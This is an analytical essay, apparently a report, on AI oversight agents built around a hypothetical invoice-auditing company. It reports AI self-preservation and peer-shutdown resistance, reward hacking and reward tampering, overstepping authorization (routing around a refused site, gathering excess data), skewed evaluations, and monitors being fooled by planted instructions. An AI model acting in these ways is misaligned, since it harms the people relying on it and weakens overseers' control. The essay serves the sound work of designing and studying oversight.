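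The evidence for favouritism beyond that is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge descriptions of images, and every model scored its own output too favourably, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. In *CAREBench* (2026), leading models graded one another's responses to child-safety risks and showed no strong preference for their own family. A high score for a model from the same family may also be deserved, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality.

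In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action both in the conversation where they had just taken it and in a new conversation where it appeared as material from a user. Across ten models, ratings were often more favourable in the original conversation.

Some differences were large. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the original one. In another test, ratings from a new conversation ranked working code above broken code about 99% of the time, compared with 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response.

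Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A developer who tests a monitor on prewritten examples from another model may therefore miss the bias, seeing excellent results in testing but much worse ones when the monitor reviews its own actions.

So the invoice company shouldn't rely on asking its payment agent after each payment whether the payment was correct, even though a follow-up question takes little extra compute once the model has processed the documents. Khullar and colleagues found that presenting the action in a new conversation largely avoids the bias, although they tested short, simple tasks rather than long agent runs. A new conversation doesn't remove shared blind spots. It doesn't guarantee detachment either, since the analysis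 agents in the Hugging Face investigation often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read.

### Another vendor, fixed rules or a person

Changing vendors can help with specific weaknesses. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered factual questions that came with a misleading appeal to authority. Adding an auditor from the same family raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 74%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested, but the best choice depended on the cue. A company worried about manipulative invoices would do better to test several auditors on such invoices than to buy the one with the best general scores.

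The models that overlap least with the leading ones tend to be weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The small models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 92% for the three leading models from different companies.

The formula for shared misses can show what this trade-off means for an audit. With unequal error rates, *p*² becomes the product of the two rates, and *p*(1 − *p*) becomes the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong. A second model then checks them all:

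| Auditor | Wrong decisions caught, out of 80 | Correct decisions disputed, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (*r* = 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model (*r* = 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The weaker auditor catches more of the mistakes because it makes its own on different cases. But it also raises almost ten times as many false alarms, which someone has to deal with. These numbers come from judging pairs of answers and could be quite different for payments. On this evidence, a weaker auditor may still be worth having where mistakes do a lot of harm and false alarms are quick to check.

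Mixing strong and weak models in one panel can also reduce accuracy. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of answers, which tested safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

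Fixed rules avoid the problem of shared training. A persuasive note cannot change the result of a program that compares the order, the receipt and the invoice, and the program costs almost nothing to run. Such a program is the main reason the outside firm in the procurement example scores 3 for technology. But a rule checks only what someone wrote it to check. If it reads receipts through the same software as the payment agent, and that software cuts a receipt short, both will work from the same incomplete text. The same employee may also have written both the rule and the agent's instructions, and misunderstood the company's policy in the same way each time.

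People share no software with the agent, but they find some of the same cases difficult, such as a smudged receipt. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine AI judges. The comparison somewhat favours people, because their majority vote defined the right answer, and Kohli had only pooled labels rather than each person's judgements.

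Human checking is also the slowest remedy, so the company has to save it for the findings that matter most. A clerk who re-checks a payment should start from the original receipt, because a clerk who reads only the auditor's summary will also miss any line the auditor overlooked.

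## What should an oversight agent be allowed to do?

An oversight agent that misses faults and raises false alarms can still be useful if its powers suit its accuracy. If the invoice company's second agent wrongly alerts a clerk, the clerk loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly shuts down the payment agent, hundreds of suppliers go unpaid.

### Seven powers

The company could give its second agent any of these powers, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

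| Power | What it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm | Can the company undo it? | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Nothing by itself | Loss of privacy | No | Staff and suppliers, to whoever handles data protection |
| Alert a clerk | A loss, if the clerk acts in time | A few minutes | Yes | Rarely necessary |
| Hold a payment for approval | A wrong payment, if the clerk sees the fault | The clerk's time and a short delay | Yes | The supplier, to the clerk |
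| Block a payment | A wrong payment, even with no clerk on duty | An unpaid supplier | Yes, but not a missed deadline | The supplier, to the accounts manager |
| Suspend the payment agent or its login | All further damage by that agent | Every payment stops | Yes, but a backlog remains | The team that runs the agent, to its managers |
| Change the payment agent's instructions | A repeated fault | A new fault in many payments | Only for future payments | The team that runs the agent, if it can see the change |
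| Report to outsiders | Harm beyond the company | An innocent supplier under suspicion | No | The supplier, to whoever received the report |

A held payment goes to a clerk for a decision, while a blocked one stays refused unless somebody objects. When nobody is at work, a hold has the same effect as a block, so a payment held on Friday evening can't go through until Monday.

How much the company can undo also depends on when the oversight agent steps in. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a set-up that rolls back any command they block and tells the coding agent why. A bank transfer is harder to reverse, but the company could keep each one as a draft until the oversight agent has checked it. The oversight agent would then only need to hold a transfer, not reverse it.

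Suspending an agent makes more sense after a pattern of flags than after a single one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks commands from Claude Code, a coding agent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. The invoice company could suspend its own payment agent under a similar rule. If a supplier's agent kept sending false invoices, the company could only refuse them and complain to the supplier. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, stress that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents.

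New instructions for the payment agent affect every later invoice, so one badly worded change could do more damage than many mistaken holds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs in real time and redesigning a system, which people often do using days or weeks of data. The second agent could draft a change and leave the decision to the team that runs the payment agent.

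A report to outsiders is the hardest step to reverse. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express. Such a warning is useful because the recipients can check systems that OpenAI can't see. But if the invoice company's agent wrongly told a bank that a supplier was committing fraud, the supplier might lose its account before anyone corrected the mistake. A model that contacts an authority without being asked exposes someone else to that risk.

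### When a block is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is bad, *H* the harm that a block would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a good action. On average, a block saves *pH* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Dividing both sides by *pC* shows how large the harm has to be compared with the cost of an interruption:

*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

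The auditor in the earlier example had a precision of 16.5% when 1% of traces were bad. At that precision, blocking is worthwhile only if a bad trace would do more than about five times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one (0.835 / 0.165). At a precision of 1.9%, it would have to do about 51 times as much harm, and at 68.5%, less than half as much would be enough.

Suppose wrongly blocking a payment costs the invoice company $200 in late fees and staff time. At 16.5% precision, a flagged payment should be blocked only if the company would lose more than about $1,000 by making a bad one. That loss depends on how much of the payment the company could recover. An honest supplier that billed for too many valves will probably refund the difference, but money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone for good.

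Blocking actions can be worthwhile even if most blocks are wrong, as long as interruptions do little harm. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be right. But a wrong block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

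OpenAI reports similar results for a separate agent that reviews requests from Codex, its coding agent, to act outside a restricted environment (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In a snapshot of internal use, the reviewer saw 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A payment agent has fewer alternatives. If the monitor wrongly blocks a payment to a supplier, the agent can only wait for a clerk.

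Interruptions may also lead people to turn the monitor off. Apollo Research cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypass their organisation's security policies for AI code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything.

Stricter settings can therefore backfire. *Parallax* (2026) tried a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions. Its default setting blocked none of them and its strictest setting blocked 18. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that had learned to recognise malicious text and misread ordinary actions such as writing a file. (With only 50 actions, the default setting's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.)

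A second reviewer with a veto can do even worse. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests that software had already classified as permitted or forbidden. One model wrongly approved a single request. Requiring a second model to agree prevented this error, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests. By the blocking rule, the second model is worth adding only if the wrong approval would do more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

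Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks came from unusable output rather than a judgement about the action. When they asked a small model for a detailed, structured review, it failed to give a usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases, and each failure stopped the action. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format removed these failures. An operator who counts every stopped action as a successful catch could mistake formatting faults for effective monitoring.

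### How Watcher decides

Apollo's Watcher, which it introduced in Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), combines several of these powers. It was built mainly for coding agents. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes how the current version handles each action before it runs:

1. Fixed rules approve or refuse routine cases, about 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic.
2. A cheap, fast model scores what remains and passes anything doubtful to a stronger model. About 6% of all actions get this far.
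3. The stronger model scores the action again. If the score is high enough, Watcher either refuses the action and tells the agent why, or asks the user to approve, reject or revise it.

Fewer than one action in 1,000 is blocked. A company can set one score at which the monitor asks a person and a higher score at which it refuses the action automatically. In Apollo Research's sample settings, Watcher flags typed commands that score 4 or higher and refuses those that score 8 or higher.

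The scores run from 1 to 10 and measure expected severity, so a harmless step can score highly if serious harm is likely to follow. For example, an agent that has followed planted instructions and now wants to open a file of passwords has not leaked anything yet, but letting it continue has little benefit. Apollo recommends never blocking actions that score 1 to 3 and always blocking those that score 9 or 10. The score stands in for *p* × *H* in the blocking rule, and the customer's threshold reflects the harm interruptions cause. But the scale has no units, so a company can't compare a 6 with a $200 late fee. To choose a threshold sensibly, it would have to look at which actions Watcher stops at each score.

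One of Apollo's examples of an action with a severity score of 9 is sending money without clear, exact and informed authorisation. A payment agent sends money routinely, so the same transfer could be scored as routine or very severe depending on whether Watcher recognises the authorisation. Apollo calls the judgement about authorisation the most important one behind a score.

In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10, including all at 9 and 10, and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Apollo tuned Watcher's models and thresholds on its own evaluations, which used failures Apollo inserted into real sessions.

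Watcher can also influence what the agent does next. A slower monitor reviews longer stretches of a session and can insert a suggestion into the agent's context when it finds a problem. Apollo Research says agents generally follow these suggestions. If Watcher notices a glaring danger that the agent did not cause, such as a backdoor already in the code, it can also block the agent's work until the agent fixes the problem. An equivalent monitor at the invoice company might find an old error in the supplier file and stop payments until the payment agent corrected it. That may be helpful, but the monitor would then be assigning work as well as preventing harm, and the company should decide separately whether to allow that.

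Appeals are simple when the person affected is an engineer at the same company. Apollo Research says engineers can see each decision with its explanation and history. Security staff can lock some settings and leave others to the engineers. A supplier whose payment is late can't see any of this, so the invoice company would have to tell suppliers whom to contact.

### Should a monitor stop an agent without asking?

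In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer uses the volume argument to call for guardian agents that can redirect or block other agents. The strongest evidence for his position is that people perform badly when software asks them to approve one action after another.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine permission request. 13.6% of them refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

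Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that many users have stopped reading the requests.

For the invoice company, the best choice depends on how carefully its clerks read. Suppose again that 16.5% of flagged payments are bad and a wrong block costs $200, and that a clerk's review costs $10. The average loss per flagged payment would then be:

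| What the company does with flagged payments | A bad payment loses $1,000 | A bad payment loses $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays them all | $165 | $1,650 |
| Blocks them all | $167 | $167 |
| Holds them for a clerk who catches 95% of bad ones | $18 | $93 |
| Holds them for a clerk who catches 13.6% | $153 | $1,436 |

A careful clerk is the best option in both columns, but an inattentive one is hardly better than no check and, for large losses, far worse than an automatic block. The company can make careful review more likely by asking for approval less often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although people may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

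The opposing view is that an AI auditor should only read and report, because someone could misuse or hijack any further power. A supplier's note that manipulates a read-only auditor might produce a false report, but if the same note manipulated a monitor that could suspend the payment agent, it could stop all of the company's payments. Simon Willison's case for plain logs, reported by Cadena 3, rests on a similar concern.

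This worry has some support. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving a command, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Plummer cites the 2010 Flash Crash to show why AI needs guardians. Trading programs reacted to one another's moves and drove the US stock market down nearly 1,000 points within minutes. But a guardian that reacts automatically to other agents could become part of a similar loop.

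People in this dispute often overlook the difference between the power to refuse and the power to approve. If the second agent can only hold payments that would otherwise go out, an attacker who tricks it into missing a fault leaves the company no worse off than without the agent. If the agent can also release payments that would otherwise need a clerk's approval, the same trick sends out a faulty payment. The reviewers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products have the power to approve, because they replace approval by a person. They may still be safer than a user who approves everything, but Anthropic concedes that its classifier is arguably worse than a person carefully reviewing each action.

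Apollo Research reserves real-time blocking for harm that is immediate and hard to reverse, such as private data leaving the company. It leaves most flawed code to a later review by a stronger model with more time. By the same reasoning, the invoice company should let its second agent hold any payment and automatically block one to a newly changed bank account, because the money may be impossible to recover. The company has less reason to let the second agent shut down the payment agent on its own authority, since holding the suspicious payments would already contain most of the damage.

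### Access to private data

Read-only access also gives an oversight agent considerable power. The agent can't undo having read someone's mail, and its reports may spread what it found. The payment agent's trace, for example, contains suppliers' bank details and perhaps an employee's explanation of why she approved a late delivery.

A tool for monitoring agents can also monitor the people who use them. According to Apollo Research, when Watcher flags a session, it can send an alert that names the user and links to the full session. A company using Watcher can store these sessions on Apollo's servers or its own. Even if it uses its own servers, the default set-up relies on models from Anthropic and Google, so the data those models process still leaves the company. Large customers can avoid this by running their own models.

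A monitor may not need to read much. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's written explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it reads. It does this mainly to keep planted instructions and persuasive excuses away from the classifier. The classifier also did better without this material on Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions. Apollo Research found that removing the agent's messages made Watcher worse, but leaving out tool outputs reduced its accuracy only slightly. So for coding agents, file contents seem to be the easiest material for a monitor to do without.

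Invoices are different because the second agent needs the warehouse receipt to check a delivery. The company could still give the agent only the quantities, prices and account numbers it needs, and leave out names and correspondence.

Agents tend to gather more data than they need if nothing prevents it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete by permitted means but that also offered a tempting unauthorised shortcut. In one task, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email searched a manager's mailbox for useful background. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded their authority in 43–61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on. Their behaviour most often conflicted with data minimisation, the rule in EU data-protection law that an organisation should use no more personal data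 than its purpose requires.

The tasks were designed to elicit overreach, so these rates don't predict how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The models also weren't acting as overseers. But an oversight agent built on one of them would probably have the same tendency, which is a reason to restrict its access instead of just telling it to be discreet.

Monitors may also miss this behaviour in the agents they watch. By default, both Watcher and Anthropic's classifier let routine reading through without having a model check it, because reading changes nothing. That saves time and money, but it exempts from that check the kind of overreach that Cao and colleagues saw most often.

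### Limits nobody wrote down

An oversight agent often has to decide whether an action was allowed when no rule covers it. Cao and colleagues define an agent's authority partly by "implicit professional norms". Most people would agree that these norms forbid searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email, but many cases are less clear.

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026, an agent was gathering public data on medical spending. When the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, refused it access, the agent tried another route. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should have treated this as a red flag. That seems right if the refusal was a deliberate limit, but a sensible person would also try again if a link were broken. More broadly, Arora complains that companies are deploying monitors without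 specifying what agents may do, which leaves the monitors to check against a vague idea of good behaviour.

Models can apply written permissions fairly well. In another test, Jing and colleagues gave eight systems the same action with different evidence of permission, such as a refund under an authorisation that was either still active or already withdrawn. Two of the systems matched the experts' verdict in all 160 cases. A filter that looked only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because an action such as a refund doesn't look dangerous in itself.

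Inferring permission from a conversation seems harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's instructions to the classifier already treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The company says it hasn't found a change in wording that fixes the problem without doing more harm than good.

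*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect the limits of a security assignment, avoids some of this ambiguity. Its graders use a list of forbidden actions, each based on a clause the agent has seen. The invoice company could similarly require its second agent to cite a written rule whenever it blocks a payment.

Suppose payments above $5,000 need a manager's signature, and a supplier sends two invoices for $4,900 on the same day. No rule forbids paying both, but many accountants would suspect the supplier of splitting one bill to avoid the signature. The oversight agent has no rule to cite, so it should hold the payments and ask a manager. If she decides that invoices from one supplier on the same day count together, the company can add that to its policy. The agent can then block the next such pair, and the supplier can see which rule to dispute.

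## How could an auditor come to pursue aims nobody gave it?

An auditor with no rule for the two $4,900 invoices may apply its own standard instead of asking a manager. If it does so every time, the company has a policy that nobody adopted. This is probably the most ordinary way for an auditor to acquire an aim nobody gave it. Aims can also come from the auditor's reward, its model's earlier training, text it reads, or the usefulness of having more access. An auditor with no aims of its own can still give one to the primary agent.

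An auditor can come to pursue aims nobody gave it without wanting anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from a goal that the system actually uses to choose between actions. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in but has no goal. If an auditor's actions leave a company's suppliers unpaid, the company will care whichever kind of aim was involved, but the two kinds need different explanations.

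### A mandate that leaves the choice open

Suppose the auditor's mandate is to hold payments that look wrong and to avoid delaying suppliers. A supplier that stops deliveries when it is paid late sends an invoice 2% above the agreed price. The mandate doesn't rank these two aims, so the auditor settles a question of company policy whether it holds the payment or lets it through.

More detailed instructions reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a policy has to choose one reading of any contested term. Even a policy that clearly defines "harmful content" may leave many cases where it is uncertain whether the content is harmful enough to remove.

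In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use "silent value completion" to mean that a model judging answers picks a winner without declaring the extra assumption it needed. They gave six open-weight models pairs of answers to judge, along with the correct result of comparing each pair on five criteria. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the model had to reply that the winner was undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned counting which answer won on more criteria.

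None of the six models made a mistake when the criteria did not conflict. But on 1,345 pairs where the criteria did conflict, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it always chose the one that won on more criteria, even though the models had been told not to use that rule.

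Those models either had no step-by-step reasoning or ran with it turned off. In a further test of three models with reasoning turned on, there were only two violations in 9,720 judgements. So a capable auditor can probably follow a clear rule, but reasoning can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. When the trade-offs were left unspecified and the judge had to read the answers themselves, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

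Even a complete rule leaves the auditor some discretion. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to comparisons that raters had scored on a set of criteria. The rule's result contradicted a rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it was based on that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it was based on the average of other raters' scores. Two managers at the invoice company might likewise agree that a serious mismatch justifies a hold but disagree about which mismatches are serious. The auditor will apply the rule according to its own view of what is serious.

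A vague mandate produces an aim only if the auditor resolves the open question in the same direction most of the time. If it held half of the disputed invoices at random, suppliers would suffer, but the result would not be a policy. The 577 matching choices suggest that models lean in a consistent direction, at least on simple comparisons. Pan and colleagues make no claim about why, or about what the models intended.

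### A reward for the wrong thing

Suppose the company trains its auditor with a reward of 1 for each true finding and a deduction of *c* for each false alarm. If a payment has a chance *p* of being bad, a flag earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and letting the payment through earns nothing. The auditor therefore scores best by flagging whenever:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The company wanted bad payments stopped, but it rewarded the auditor for flags. If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a true finding (*c* = 1), the auditor maximizes its reward by flagging payments that are more likely bad than good. If there is no penalty for false alarms (*c* = 0), it does so by flagging every payment that has any chance of being bad, which in practice means all of them.

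The right value of *c* is the company's loss from a wrong hold divided by its loss from a bad payment. If a bad payment costs $1,000 and a wrong hold costs $200, *c* should be 0.2, and the auditor would flag payments with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. If the company sets *c* at 0.02 because false alarms seem like a minor nuisance, the auditor will flag any payment with more than about a 2% chance of being bad, as if one bad payment were as costly as 50 wrong holds.

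Punishing missed faults has a similar effect. If the auditor also loses *m* for each bad payment it lets through, the threshold becomes *c* / (1 + *m* + *c*). With *c* = 1, a deduction of 3 for each missed fault lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. A company that has just suffered a fraud might well add such a deduction without realizing how many more honest suppliers the auditor will hold up.

Rewarding the auditor whenever a clerk upholds its flag has a different flaw, which is that training favours whatever persuades the clerk. If a delivery note explains a mismatch, a summary that leaves out the note may win the clerk's agreement more often than a complete one. Training would then reinforce the omission, even if the auditor had no plan to deceive anyone.

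None of this can happen unless the reward shapes the auditor. A company that rents a finished model and gives it written instructions isn't training it, so the model gets no reward for its findings. But if the company tries ten sets of instructions on last year's invoices and keeps the one that produces the most findings, it has in effect selected for *c* = 0. So has a company that chooses its vendor by catch rate alone.

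### Goals left over from training

An AI agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to find doors or to find red things, since both goals earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to find red things might navigate skilfully to the furniture.

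The invoice auditor could learn something similar. If every fraud in its training examples involved a newly added supplier, looking for new suppliers would earn the same reward as looking for fraud. An auditor that learned to look for new suppliers would, once deployed, hold payments to honest ones and approve inflated bills from an old one.

A simple filter that did this would have a bad rule but no goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the auditor has a goal of its own only if it searches among possible actions for those that serve the goal. For instance, it might request one document after another from a new supplier until something fails to match. They call a trained model that searches in this way a *mesa-optimiser*, and note that its objective "is not specified directly by the programmers". They also stress that many trained models are not optimisers, and that the conditions that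 produce one are very poorly understood.

Their argument was theoretical. More recent experiments show that habits learned in training can carry over into other tasks, though they don't show that the models search for ways to reach a goal in this sense. In Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests afterwards, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward.

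The behaviour depended on what the model could see of its situation, so an auditor built on such a model might work honestly until the company gave it a running count of its findings. The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws. Testing may not reveal the problem either. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

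Some models also seem to start out reluctant to condemn others. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that in simulated tasks, eight leading models acted to protect another AI system from being shut down. In some tasks, the model was an evaluator whose honest grade would have triggered the shutdown. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone. The models only read about their past dealings with the other system in other material.

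*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that they skewed their evaluations but could not confirm by how much. In four models, it also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference. Loyalty among AIs therefore seems not to explain the skew, and the replication did not establish what does. An invoice auditor whose report decides whether the company replaces the payment agent might judge that agent leniently for the same unknown reason.

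### Text that redirects the auditor

An auditor has to read what people and other agents wrote, and a language model receives that material as text, just like its instructions. Suppose the auditor finds a memo from last year in which the finance director asked three staff members to delay payments at the end of each quarter to preserve cash. The memo has expired, but if the auditor treats it as current policy, it will start holding invoices over trivial mismatches in the last week of the quarter.

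Reid and colleagues describe language models as having an "implicit trust in upstream output", because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recount a case from mid-2025 in which four AI agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

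Nobody had attacked those agents. An auditor could make the same mistake if the payment agent wrote in its trace that invoices above $3,000 need two receipts, and the auditor started enforcing this invented rule. An outsider who plants text on purpose also relies on the auditor trusting what it reads.

Text that an auditor reads can redirect it only if the auditor takes the text as an instruction or a fact and nothing else contradicts it strongly enough to override it. The new aim lasts only if the auditor encounters the text again. A misleading line in one invoice affects one verdict, but the same line in the supplier file, or in notes the auditor keeps between runs, could affect hundreds.

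### More access and a longer life

Greater access and continued operation would help with almost any auditing goal, including the one the company set, so a sufficiently capable auditor might seek both as a means to that goal. The invoice auditor would find more bad payments if it could read staff mail, and none if the company switched it off. It could ask the IT department for the purchasing manager's mailbox, use an administrator's account to grant itself access, or describe its work as too important to interrupt.

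This route depends on more conditions than the others. The auditor must plan beyond the current payment and have a way to get access. It must also pursue the same aim over many steps, and the evidence for that is mixed.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error was consistent and how much was random. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more random their failures became. The researchers expect that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They conclude that research on badly specified goals and rewards becomes relatively more important. They tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so newer models may pursue a goal consistently for longer.

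*Training a misaligned reward seeker* also reports no evidence that its model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand, though the model would do serious harm within a task. By contrast, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested resisted their own shutdown in some simulated scenarios. None of these experiments involved an auditor that ran for months.

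An auditor's access can also grow without any effort on its part. Chetan Arora, the Monash academic, speaking of agents in general, told The Indian Express that as they gain tools, what they can do may gradually expand without anyone reassessing whether it still suits the original task. If the accounts department lets its auditor search staff mail for one investigation and forgets to withdraw the permission, the auditor ends up with the same power that a scheming one would have sought. Auditors seem much more likely to gain excess power through forgotten permissions than by seeking it.

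### When verdicts become the payment agent's objective

An auditor with none of these faults can still change what the company gets, because the payment agent may learn to avoid its flags.

Suppose the payment agent receives an unusual but correct invoice. It can pay today and earn a discount, which is worth 10 points to the company. Or it can set the invoice aside for the accounts department, which is worth 6. The auditor flags 30% of such payments, and each flag takes 20 points off the agent's score. To the agent, paying today is worth:

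10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4

The agent sets the invoice aside, and the company gets 6 points instead of 10. The agent would pay it today only if the chance of a flag fell below 20% or the penalty fell below about 13 points.

If a flag really does 20 points of harm to the company, the agent has chosen well. But if a flag only takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, worth perhaps 1 point, paying today is worth 9.7 points to the company, which loses 3.7 points every time the agent chooses the safe option. This trade-off came from the auditor's error rate and from a penalty that somebody may have picked because it was a round number, and nobody at the company decided that avoiding a flag was worth that much.

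The auditor's statistics would not show that the company was losing discounts. Once the agent stops making unusual payments, the auditor has little left to flag and raises fewer false alarms, so the company sees a well-behaved agent and an accurate auditor.

This requires that flags penalize the agent, that the agent can predict them, and that it has an alternative. The penalty can also come from outside training. An agent that receives the reason for each blocked payment can adjust within the same session, and staff who are tired of alerts may rewrite its instructions to produce fewer. Training adds a further danger because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a model trained on a grader's signal comes under pressure to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

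A monitor can also steer an agent by changing its limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a monitor that watches a procurement agent for patterns over a quarter. If dealings with newly discovered suppliers keep approaching the limits on confidential information, the monitor may lower the amount the agent can commit on its own, or require a person to review every new supplier. These are reasonable precautions, but they also make established suppliers the easier choice, so the monitor is in effect setting purchasing policy.

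The best evidence for this indirect route comes from audits run by people. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied government purchasing in Chile. The national audit agency used cut-offs to decide which public bodies to audit more often, so the study could compare bodies just above a cut-off with those just below it. Audited bodies afterwards held fewer public auctions and bought more by direct contract, the less competitive method that the government was trying to discourage. More of their contracts went to small and local firms, and to suppliers they had used before.

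The checklist apparently caused this. The audit protocol had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. In practice, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. An official who held an auction therefore looked worse than an equally careful one who used a direct contract. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of officials surveyed thought the overall consequences of a detected infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income.

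Gerardino and colleagues report the result surprised the audit agency's leaders, who had assumed audits would, if anything, lead to more auctions. Officials classed more than half of the shift as "emergency" purchases, the justification they are most prone to overuse. The auditors had no hidden aim, and each infraction they recorded may have been genuine.

AI agents have no careers to protect, so the Chilean figures don't apply to them. The mechanism might apply, because it requires only an auditor built to find as many infractions as possible and an agent with some choice of procedure. An invoice auditor that runs 20 checks on a payment to a foreign supplier and five on a domestic one would meet the first condition.

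### Telling an aim from an error

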